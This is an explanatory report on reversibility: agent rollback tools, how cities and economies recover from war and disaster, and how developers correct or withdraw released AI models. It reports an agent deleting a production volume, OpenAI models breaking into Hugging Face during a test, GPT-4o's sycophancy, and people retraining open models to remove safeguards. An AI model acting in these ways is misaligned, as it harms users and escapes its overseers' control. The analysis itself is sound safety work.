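### Undo mechanisms for agents

Railway responded by delaying every volume deletion, including those ordered by an agent, for 48 hours, during which the deletion can be reversed. The delay uses some extra storage, and it helps only if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes a volume at six on Friday evening and the staff return at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours have passed and the deletion can no longer be reversed.

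*GoEX* (Patil et al., 2024) proposes a more general approach, in which an agent acts first and the user checks the result afterwards instead of approving every action in advance. This is safe only if the user can reverse a bad result or the possible harm is already limited, so GoEX provides for both. A user may be able to undo an agent's database edit but not a sent email, so they might limit the damage from emails by allowing the agent to write only to colleagues.

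Several later systems apply the idea of a saga to agents. As *POLAR* (2026) explains, SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step when it draws up the task, and carries these out in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of the actions its agents have taken, and a separate agent reverses them if a measure of the system's condition gets worse. *POLAR* objects that people can inspect these rollbacks only after the action. It proposes planning how to reverse an action before taking it, and blocking the action if the reversal is too unlikely to work. But it checks the plan against the system's current state without fully simulating the state the action would produce, so a plan that looks sound could still fail.

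Completely rolling back an agent would also erase what it had learned from its mistake, so it might make the same one again. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent and its surroundings to an earlier point but keeps a record of previous attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) does something similar, and gives the agent a tool for requesting a rollback when its current approach is not working. The tool helps only if the agent recognises that something has gone wrong. The agent at PocketOS apparently considered the deletion a sensible step, so it probably would not have requested a rollback.

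Such tools are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, calls rollback the rarest of the capabilities it examined. It distinguishes correcting an agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. The last is the rarest and matters most. The survey also notes that two widely used tests of agents, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one. *UndoBench* (2026) partly fills this gap by testing recovery separately from task performance.

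Some actions, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger, will remain impossible to undo however good rollback tools become. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that every tool an agent uses come with a declaration of how reversible its actions are, explicitly covering disclosure of information. Developers could then let an agent take reversible actions freely and require a person's approval for the rest, relying on prevention where recovery is impossible. This requires the declarations to be accurate. A widely used standard for connecting agents to tools already includes labels for destructive actions, but it warns developers not to trust the labels unless they trust the tool's supplier.

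## How societies recover from war, disaster and economic collapse

A society has no backup to restore, so after a war or a financial crash, people rebuild with whatever is left. Studies of bombed cities found that they typically regained their old standing within 20 years. Studies of national incomes found that losses from banking crises and storms can last at least a decade or two. These studies measured different things, so anyone who counts on society to recover has to say which kind of recovery they mean.

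### Bombed cities in Japan and Vietnam

During the Second World War, American bombers destroyed about 2.2 million buildings in 66 Japanese cities, almost half of the total, and killed 300,000 people. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) used the bombing to test whether a huge but temporary shock permanently changes a city's size relative to others in its country.

They followed the populations of 303 cities from 1925 to 1965. Bombers had left about 80% of these virtually untouched, which provided a comparison. If $s$ is the logarithm of a city's share of the national population, and $\nu$ is the shock to that share during the war, then

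$$s_{1960} - s_{1947} = (\rho - 1)\,\nu + \text{other influences}$$

Here $\rho$ is the fraction of the shock that persists. The coefficient on the shock is zero if a bombed city stays permanently smaller ($\rho = 1$) and −1 if it regains all the population it lost ($\rho = 0$). To isolate the effect of the bombing, Davis and Weinstein used only the part of each city's wartime population change that they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings per resident.

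The coefficient was −1.05, which means the typical city had fully regained its relative size by 1960. But bombers might have hit fast-growing cities harder, and those would have grown quickly after the war anyway. After adjusting for prewar growth, Davis and Weinstein estimated that cities had made up about three-quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. The margin of error on the 1965 figure is wide enough that over a quarter of the loss could still have remained. Their follow-up, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, found that cities typically regained even the specific industries they had before the war.

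Much of this recovery came from people returning home. In the 144 cities with casualties, deaths averaged only 1% of the population, and most of the other residents who were gone had left because their houses had burned down. The atomic bombs immediately killed at least 20.8% of Hiroshima's residents and 8.5% of Nagasaki's, yet both cities returned to their prewar growth trends, Hiroshima a little later than most.

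Davis and Weinstein attribute recovery to lasting advantages of location, such as a harbour or a plain. Yamagishi (2023) found that Hiroshima's destroyed centre regained its population density in five years, although it did not have especially good natural conditions or transport. In Yamagishi's model, people and businesses benefit from being near one another, and they rebuilt the centre partly because they expected others to do the same. If the model is right, the centre could have stayed empty had people expected nobody to return.

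A city can also recover as a whole while parts of it do not. Tokyo's population recovered after the war, but Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes slightly worse social and economic outcomes decades later in the places that the firebombing hit.

*The Long Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam* (2011), by Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland, compared Vietnamese districts that American forces had bombed to different degrees. By 2002 the bombing had left no negative effect on local poverty, consumption, infrastructure, literacy or population density. Because bombers may have chosen poorer or richer places, Miguel and Roland relied on a district's distance from the old border between North and South, where the bombing was heaviest. They later found they had placed the districts about two degrees of latitude too far north. Their *Corrigendum to "The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam"*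 (2023) reports that the correction changed the estimates only modestly.

Laos did worse than Vietnam. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) argues that the legacy of American bombing held back the country's economic development, and Laos remains one of the world's poorest countries. Many of the small bombs dropped there did not explode and are still in the ground, where they endanger farmers. But Vietnam has unexploded bombs too, so they cannot be the only reason Laos did worse.

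### Incomes after crises and cyclones

Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, estimated how a country's growth usually changes in the years after a crisis begins, then added up those changes to trace the path of its output. They found no significant rebound after financial crises. In a later summary, *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018), they put the lasting loss across 190 countries at 5% of output for a balance of payments crisis (in which a country runs short of foreign currency), 10% for a banking crisis and 15% for both together.

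Later research has largely supported Cerra and Saxena's estimate for banking crises, but not their estimate for civil wars. Teulings and Zubanov, in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, objected that Cerra and Saxena's method gives unreliable answers if the assumed pattern of growth is slightly wrong. They used a more robust method on 99 countries and still found that banking crises reduced output by about 10%, with little sign of recovery. Cerra and Saxena had also reported a partial rebound after civil wars, but Mueller (2012), in a comment on *Growth Dynamics*, showed that they had coded the wars misleadingly. With correct coding, the average civil war reduced output by 18%, more than any other type of crisis Cerra and Saxena had studied.

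Whatever causes a crisis may also continue to reduce output on its own, which makes the effect of the crisis hard to isolate. *Price of War* (2026) finds that output falls by almost 10% where a war of average intensity takes place, but it does not attribute the whole fall to war, because a weak economy can help to start a civil war. Studies of storms avoid this problem because a country's economy does not influence where a cyclone goes.

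Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, reconstructed every country's exposure to every tropical cyclone from 1950 to 2008, using weather records rather than governments' reports of damage. They compared each country's growth with its own growth just before and after each storm. They considered four possible outcomes: that a disaster stimulates growth, that new buildings and machines eventually leave a country richer, that income returns to its old trend, or that it never does. The data fitted only the last, and each extra metre per second of wind, averaged over a country for a year, lowered income per person by 0.37% two decades later.

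Hsiang and Jina set their results beside earlier estimates, including those of Cerra and Saxena for crises:

| Shock | Loss of income per person | Years after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclone exposure, one standard deviation | 3.6% | 20 |
| Cyclone exposure, 90th percentile | 7.4% | 20 |
| Cyclone exposure, 99th percentile | 14.9% | 20 |
| Currency crisis | 4.0% | 10 |
| Banking crisis | 7.5% | 10 |

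The loss from a cyclone is hard to see because a 7.4% loss spread over 15 years lowers growth by only about half a percentage point a year, which is difficult to distinguish from an economy's normal fluctuations. Construction also often booms for a year or two, which can make the country seem to be benefiting from the disaster. If another storm hits before income recovers, its losses add to those from the first.

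Other research on cyclones has found effects ranging from gains to large losses, so the size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. But a later study of 41 countries, *The social costs of tropical cyclones*, also reports that cyclones can harm development for more than a decade. Hsiang and Jina found smaller losses in countries with more experience of cyclones, and think this is because people there have already paid for protection.

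### Shares, levels and growth rates

Suppose a country's income is 100 and grows by 2% a year. A crisis cuts it to 90, and then growth returns to 2%.

Whether and when the country recovers depends on the measure. Its growth rate recovers the next year, and its income passes 100 again after a little over five years. But income never returns to the path it was on before the crisis. After 20 years it is about 134, when it would otherwise have been 149. To close the gap in that time, the country would have had to grow by about 2.5% a year. Central Banking's *Output does not rebound, but recovers in the long run* reports the same pattern in a study of 88 banking crises, where the growth rate recovered but output stayed below its earlier path.

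Davis and Weinstein measured each city's share of the national population, a method that would miss a loss spread evenly across the country. If the war had left every city in Japan 10% smaller than it would otherwise have been, no city's share would have changed, and they would have found no lasting effect. The comparison between Vietnamese districts has the same limitation. It shows that bombing did not leave the worst-hit districts behind the others, but it cannot show how rich Vietnam would have been without the war. Japan's income per person did pass its prewar level in the 1950s, but the city population shares do not show that.

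The most demanding comparison is with the path a country was on before the crisis, and researchers have to guess how that path would have continued. If a country was growing unsustainably fast before its banks failed, extending that growth into the future will exaggerate the loss. Cerra and Saxena reply that countries do not typically boom before crises. They also warn of the opposite error, in which forecasters gradually lower their estimate of what an economy could produce until it matches what it does produce, so the gap closes without anybody becoming richer. American forecasters did this after the financial crisis of 2008.

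Nor can economists easily tell a permanent loss from one that takes many decades to fade. Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, review 40 years of argument over this, in which the answer often depended on technical choices such as how many past years a model takes into account. Some models found that the American economy bounces back from most of a recession, but the bounce was very small in other countries. (Economists use "hysteresis" more loosely than ecologists, for any temporary shock with lasting effects.)

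As with the restored wetlands, the difference hardly matters to people who need the recovery within their lifetimes. Suphaphiphat and Shi (2022) studied 192 countries and found that the size of the lasting damage depends on the kind of shock and on conditions before it, so preparation could help. Cerra and Saxena conclude that governments should concentrate on preventing crises, and use stimulus and safety nets when prevention fails.

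### The Black Death

The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed between a third and a half of the population in about five years. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues estimate in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* that England had about 4.8 million people just before the plague arrived and 2.6 million in 1351. The plague kept returning, and England's population went on shrinking for about a century and did not reach 4.8 million again until the 1600s, more than ten generations after the first outbreak.

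English institutions recovered from the Black Death within a few years. The king called off a meeting of Parliament because of the plague, but in 1349, while people were still dying, his government issued an order to hold down wages. Parliament turned the order into a statute in 1351. Courts went on settling inheritances, including the many that the plague deaths created.

Output per person recovered too, and then rose well above its earlier level. A simple model of a farming economy shows why. Suppose that output depends on the number of workers, $N$, and the amount of land, $A$, as

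$$Y = c\,N^{0.6}A^{0.4} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{Y}{N} = c\left(\frac{A}{N}\right)^{0.4}$$

where $c$ stands for farming methods, which do not change. If the population falls from 4.8 million to 2.6 million and the land stays as it was, each survivor has 85% more land. Total output falls by 31%, but output per person rises by 28%. The survivors can stop farming the worst fields and can demand higher wages, which is what the government was trying to prevent.

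Output per person is therefore a poor measure of recovery from anything that kills people. In this model it rises because nearly half the population has died. A modern economy depends much less on land and would not gain in the same way, but the average would still leave out the dead. Population has the same flaw, because it counts the 4.8 million people living in England in the 1600s but not those who died in 1349. The formula for expected loss includes these deaths in the temporary loss, $T$, even though they are permanent.

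National averages also hide how unequally people suffered. In many towns, Christians blamed Jews for the plague, and in Strasbourg alone they murdered hundreds.

### Whether people could rebuild after a global collapse

Ord uses the Black Death as evidence that civilisation is tough, because Europe lost so many people without collapsing. A worldwide disaster might kill a larger share of the population and leave no functioning region. In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined whether such a collapse would lead directly to extinction, within about a generation. She judged this exceedingly unlikely if half the world's people died and the infrastructure survived, and very unlikely if 90% died in a disaster that also wrecked infrastructure and cooled the climate, as a nuclear war might. In her worst case 99.99% died, leaving about 800,000 people, and she still thought extinction fairly unlikely.

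The main reason for optimism is that the survivors would be scattered. Suppose the 800,000 live in 1,000 separate groups, each with only a 1% chance of surviving. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. But if they all need the same thing to survive, such as the return of enough sunlight to grow crops, having many groups offers little protection.

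*Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, a 2019 paper by Seth Baum and colleagues, treats the return of farming and of industry as separate steps beyond survival, which the survivors of a catastrophe might or might not manage. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future*, thinks they probably would manage both, even after the loss of 99% of the population. His conclusion depends on what the survivors would have left to work with.

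Survivors of a catastrophe would need food at once. Suppose the world has four months of food in store. If a pandemic quickly killed 90% of people and left the stores intact, the survivors would have 40 months of food, enough to last through several harvests. If crops failed first, people would eat most of the stores before they starved, so the same number of survivors would have much less food. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. After either kind of disaster, survivors would still have domesticated crops and animals that took early farmers thousands of years to breed.

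Knowledge would survive in books, but much practical skill would survive only in the people who have it. If one person in 100,000 has a particular skill, 800,000 survivors will include about eight who have it. If the figure is one in a million, there is only a 55% chance that at least one survivor has it, and that person may be on a different continent from the people who need help. Many modern products require thousands of such specialists, along with customers and suppliers, so a small population could know in principle how to make a computer chip but be unable to make one. It would have to begin with older, simpler technology.

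Fuel is the most disputed of these requirements. The first industrial economies grew on coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and people have burned much of it. Ord thinks rebuilding would be easier than building the first time, because abandoned mines would give access to coal that was out of reach in the eighteenth century and survivors could reforge iron from old railings without smelting ore. MacAskill is more worried. He thinks that enough easily reached coal remains for now but that people may use it up, which he considers a reason to leave some in the ground. Charcoal could replace coal for some purposes, as it still does in some Brazilian ironmaking, but making it takes a lot of forest.

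History provides little evidence about whether survivors could rebuild industry. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors who lost it would develop it again. But the Industrial Revolution happened only once, and every later industrial country could copy an earlier one. Survivors would have machines and manuals to copy but perhaps nobody to trade with, and no past society has been in that situation.

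Survivors might have plenty of time to recover. Ord puts the risk of extinction from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so even a recovery that took 10,000 years would carry a natural extinction risk of only about 1%. However, that estimate is for today's large, widespread population, and a disease or a volcanic eruption could more easily wipe out a few hundred thousand people.

Haydn Belfield, in the 2023 chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk*, is less confident that societies would recover, and also asks what sort of civilisation would return. People who had rebuilt after decades of famine and fighting might end up with harsher governments than the ones they lost. Someone who measured only output would count an industrialised world under permanent tyranny as a recovery. All of these writers discuss survivors who are free to rebuild, so their arguments give no reason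 to expect recovery from a gradual loss of human influence to AI.

### A record that only survivors can write

Humanity has survived every global disaster in its past, including ice ages and enormous volcanic eruptions. This record is not strong evidence of resilience, because if humanity had died out, no historian would be here to study it. *Anthropic Shadow*, a 2010 paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, analyses this effect.

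Suppose that a certain kind of catastrophe had a chance $P$ of happening in the past, and that humanity or its ancestors had a chance $Q$ of surviving it. In some possible histories the catastrophe happened and killed everyone, and these contain no historians. Among the histories that do contain historians, the share in which the catastrophe occurred is

$$\frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}$$

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening ($P$) and people have a 10% chance of surviving it ($Q$), it would appear in only about 9% of the histories that anyone could write. Every one of those histories would also record that people survived. The same would be true if $Q$ were 99%, so historians could not tell from the survival record alone whether the chance of surviving had been 10% or 99%.

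The philosopher Teruji Thomas has argued that this is not really a bias in estimates of risk. One reason to doubt that it is a bias is that people's existence is evidence, since people are more likely to exist in a world where catastrophes are rare or easy to survive. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give this evidence. But even on the most favourable view, survival is much weaker evidence than a long record in which failures would have been visible.

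The problem applies only to disasters that could have left no observers. When the Norse settlements in Greenland died out in the fifteenth century, people elsewhere survived to write about it. A smaller version still affects the economic studies. A country that breaks up, as Yugoslavia did, stops producing national accounts, and a failed state may not produce any. Both are likely to be missing from averages of how countries fared after a war. Davis and Weinstein avoided this by choosing cities by their 1925 population, before the bombing, so a city that never recovered would have stayed in the sample.

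### What the successful recoveries shared

The bombing of Japan was heaviest in the last five months of the war, and there was none after August 1945. In England, by contrast, plague returned every decade or so, and the population did not begin a lasting recovery for about a century. Ending the cause of the damage is not enough by itself to bring recovery, since a cyclone passes in days and incomes still do not recover.

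The bombed Japanese cities also had help from places that escaped the bombing. Cities with more than a third of the urban population, including Kyoto, were virtually untouched, and refugees could live elsewhere until they could return. Government money for rebuilding particular cities made little difference. The four most heavily destroyed cities grew by between 55% and 96% from 1947 to 1960, and this money accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. However, most food aid and industrial support went to the whole country, and Davis and Weinstein did not count it. A worldwide disaster might leave no untouched cities to take people in.

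Each society that recovered also kept part of what it needed to rebuild. Japan lost buildings but kept nearly all of its skilled people, while England lost people but kept its fields, courts and tools. In the Americas, disease and conquest killed perhaps 90% of the native population in the century and a half after 1492. The outsiders who arrived came to take over and stayed, and the Aztec and Inca states never returned.

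Greece shows how long recovery can take when skills disappear as well. Its palaces burned around 1200 BC, and the small class of clerks who could write apparently disappeared with them. Greeks did not write again for about four centuries, until they borrowed an alphabet from the Phoenicians across the Mediterranean. Survivors of a worldwide collapse might have nobody to borrow from, but they would have far more books and people who could read them.

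## Whether a released AI model can be taken back

The bombed cities of Japan recovered only after the bombing stopped. Recovering from a harmful AI model may also require stopping it first, and whether it can be stopped depends on who has its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A company that keeps the weights to itself can change the model or switch it off. Once other people have the weights, the company can only ask them to stop using the model.

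Models reach users in roughly five ways, listed here from the easiest to reverse to the hardest:

| Form of release | What the developer can still change | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use | Everything | Almost at once | Work done with the model, and anything it did outside the company |
| Served from the developer's computers | The model, its instructions, its filters and its list of users | Hours to days | Advice already given, and users who depend on the model |
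| Built into customers' products | The same, but a change may break the products | At once in an emergency, otherwise months | Products designed around the old model |
| Open weights | Later versions only | Never complete | Every downloaded copy |
| Stolen weights | Nothing in the thief's copy | Never complete | An unknown number of copies in unknown hands |

A model that only staff use is the easiest to withdraw, because the company knows every user and no customer relies on it. But internal use can affect outsiders. According to ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack*, two OpenAI models in an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026.

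### Corrections after release

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) described what a developer can do about a dangerous model running on computers it controls. The developer can limit who uses the model, by blocking some people or admitting only approved ones, and how much they use it, for example by capping requests per hour. It can also limit what the model does, by filtering its answers or restricting how much it can do on its own. Finally, it can forbid certain uses, such as high-stakes ones, or withdraw the model temporarily or permanently.

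One of their hypothetical cases shows how a developer might combine these. A company raises its hourly limit on requests, and users discover they can now build agents that run without interruption. Journalists then find that somebody is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services. It then spends several months identifying the culprits and tightening its controls before raising the limit again.

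A narrow correction like this harms fewer customers than a shutdown, so a company is more likely to use it early. It has to be prepared in advance, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide who may order a correction, reserve the right to make one in their contracts, and arrange substitutes for customers whose work is critical to safety. Some corrections could start automatically when a measurement passes a set limit, but an overly sensitive limit will produce so many false alarms that staff stop believing them.

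Several developers have since used tools from this list, though not necessarily because of the 2023 paper. OpenAI has reversed an update, moved sensitive conversations to other models and withdrawn models altogether. Since August 2026 it has offered approved security teams two levels of access to its cybersecurity models, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, a policy that the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* criticises as excessive. Restricting a model from the start is also prevention, but it makes later corrections easier because the developer knows who the users are.

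### The flattering update of April 2025

The best-documented correction concerns GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started returning users to the previous version, which took about another 24 hours.

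The whole episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI spent more of that time noticing the fault than repairing it. Four kinds of checks had failed to stop the release:

- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured flattery.
- Safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
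- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for flattery, and it gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

The trial was a staged release, and it failed because people may enjoy being flattered. A larger trial that measured the same thing would probably have failed too. Users' approval may also have helped cause the fault. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing the ones that score well, and this update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the influence of the score that had been limiting flattery.

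OpenAI responded by adding tests for flattery and promising to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. The rollback could not withdraw advice that people had already acted on, and it returned users to a version with its own faults. That August, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*).

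### GPT-4o withdrawn, restored and retired

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without advance notice. Many users objected, and the next day the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August, all paying users could select it again. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on for their work. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

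*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around GPT-4o's withdrawal. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some people had spent months learning how to get good results from it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are evidence of why the most vocal users objected, but weak evidence of how many others agreed.

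After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI kept it available but reduced its use in the conversations where it seemed most likely to do harm. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had added the warmth and creative help that people missed to newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share probably understates how many users were attached to the model, because only paying users had been able to choose it since August. Even 0.1% of 500 million people would be half a million. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep the model (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed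 the ChatGPT Model*), but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Some users began building their own imitations (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

Safety may have been part of the reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. By then the company faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). If those allegations are right, retiring the model may have prevented further harm, but it did not undo the earlier harm.

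OpenAI's second withdrawal of GPT-4o came 190 days after the first. Microsoft withdrew its offensive chatbot Tay 16 hours after release, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which made up facts, after three days. *Deployment Corrections* points out that neither had been available long enough for many people to depend on it. GPT-4o, by contrast, had been ChatGPT's standard model for 451 days before OpenAI first removed it. A long detection delay therefore lets the damage grow and also gives people time to build their work and habits around a model that the developer may have to remove.

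*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety problem in itself. The worry is reasonable, but a good tool would also have loyal users, and the freelancers who lost a working method overnight had a legitimate complaint. Wu studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and concludes that a newer version may not adequately replace the old one for the people who used it.

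The case also doesn't show what OpenAI would have done in an emergency. One purpose of the August change was to simplify a confusing menu of models, which was little reason to risk losing customers. Platformer argues that developers should give users several months' notice unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. The difficult cases are in between, when a model is harming a minority of its users and withdrawing it suddenly might distress some of them.

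### Models inside other companies' products

GPT-4o remained available to some customers after February 2026. Business customers could use it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software companies could use it for longer through OpenAI's API, the interface that connects their software to its models. OpenAI plans to shut down the last two dated versions of GPT-4o's text model in the API on 14 January 2027. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated computers to run a retired model after its shutdown date.

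OpenAI could cut off these customers as quickly as anyone else, but it usually gives them notice because a company that has built a product around one model has to test the replacement and may need to rewrite parts of the product. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for its main models, three for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews. It allows itself to move faster for safety or legal reasons, which is close to what O'Brien and colleagues recommended. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data shut down with the model they are based on, so customers may lose that work.

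O'Brien and colleagues warn that an emergency shutdown might lead to deaths in some industries. They advise developers to contact the most safety-critical customers first so that those customers can switch to a simpler system or to human operators. The shutdown works much better if they have tested the substitute beforehand.

### Why copies defeat a recall

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the reversal of the April 2025 update with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI found a dangerous fault in gpt-oss-120b, it could stop distributing the model and ask websites to remove it. It could not delete the copies on other people's computers, or even locate them all.

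The recall of a released AI model has to be complete to last. If 9,900 of the 10,000 people who have downloaded a model delete it, any of the other 100 can give a perfect copy to anyone who wants one, at almost no cost. By contrast, if a carmaker recalls 10,000 cars with faulty brakes and 9,900 owners bring them in, about 99% of the danger is gone. Eradicating an invasive species also has to be complete to last, but leftover copies of a model can be harder to find, since one can sit on a disk in a drawer.

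The developer can publish a corrected version, which helps if the fault is accidental and users want it fixed. It does not help against misuse, because anyone who wants the dangerous version can keep using it. Users can also make a model more dangerous than it was at release. According to Casper and colleagues, people have trained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Once one skilled team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, everyone else can download it.

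Removing a released model from popular websites makes it harder to find, and running the largest models requires expensive computers that few people have. These obstacles may stop a casual user but are unlikely to stop a government or a well-funded criminal group.

Even developers of open models accept that release is irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was written with staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models. It notes that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Keeping a model closed for a while therefore has option value, provided that the developer learns something in the meantime.

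Z.AI used the delay in this way for GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then served it more widely from controlled computers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. It could have withdrawn the model at any point before publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues advise developers to test, before publishing weights, what a well-resourced person could make the model do with further training, since that training can change how the released version behaves. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against malicious retraining before release.

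### Stolen weights

Stealing a model creates the same problem as releasing it, but without the preparation that can come before a release. The developer may not have finished testing the model or warned anybody about its abilities, and may not learn of the theft for months. Even if the thief's computer were recovered, nobody could prove that it had held the only stolen copy.

Sharing weights with a limited group carries a similar risk. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Letting people download a model is therefore harder to reverse than letting them use it on the developer's own computers, even if every recipient has signed an agreement.

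O'Brien and colleagues imagine how a leak might also affect other companies. In their example, criminals use a leaked model to work out how to defeat the filters on a rival company's stronger one. The rival cannot fix its filters fast enough, so it withdraws its own model, studies the leaked one and returns to service with better defences. The second company's recovery succeeds, but the leaked model is still in circulation. (A leaked training method can outlast any particular model, because rivals can use it to build their own.)

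### What openness offers defenders and researchers

Researchers also benefit from having a copy of a model's weights that the developer cannot take back. They can study the model's internal workings, which the usual interface to a closed model does not permit, and can repeat an experiment years later even if the developer has retired the model. Casper and colleagues note that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a system close to the most advanced ones.

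Security teams also benefit from open models, because they can run them on their own computers without sending confidential records to another company. ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* gives this as one reason why Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model after the July 2026 break-in. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders, though the company's business depends on open models. ORF Middle East adds that American developers give their most capable hacking models to only a few hundred approved organisations, and that nobody drawing up such a list can predict who will be attacked next. The control that makes a model recallable therefore also keeps it from defenders who are not on the list.

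How much the benefit to defenders offsets the danger depends on whether they can act on what they learn from a model. A software company might fix a flaw in its product within a day of finding it. A hospital might use the same model to find 50 weaknesses in its old equipment but need years to replace it, and an attacker needs only one of them. Tse and colleagues accept that the net effect depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers gain new abilities.

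In June 2026, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had caught up with closed ones, so restricting closed models no longer kept dangerous hacking abilities from criminals. The Singapore Consensus estimates a gap of 3 to 12 months, which gives restrictions a little more value because defenders can make many repairs in that time. But if Uren is right, the least cautious of the leading developers decides what everyone can get, and the others cannot reverse that by being careful later.

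Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that people raised similar alarms about open models in 2019 and 2023, and that the alarm passed both times. This is a good reason to distrust vague warnings, but it is weaker evidence about models with capabilities the earlier ones lacked. Nor do past harmless releases make a harmful one reversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) more usefully suggests judging open models by their capabilities, since the ten most downloaded range from a small, cheap language model to systems from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Being unable to recall a model hardly matters if it adds nothing to what people can already obtain.

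### Unlearning as a repair

If nobody can retrieve a model, a developer might hope to remove its dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. Machine unlearning is meant to do this by training the finished model to lose that knowledge while keeping the rest. This is much cheaper than building a new model without that knowledge.

Unlearning has so far worked poorly against people who have the model's weights. Casper and colleagues report that a modest amount of further training has consistently restored what the best methods were supposed to remove. The inventors of these methods often report strong resistance, but outside testers have usually defeated the methods with much less effort than those reports suggest. Tse and colleagues conclude that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. The methods that resist longest also tend to damage the model's general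 knowledge and fluency.

Unlearning is more useful for a model that stays on the developer's computers, where users generally cannot retrain it and the developer can add filters and monitoring. Making the knowledge hard to reach may then be enough.

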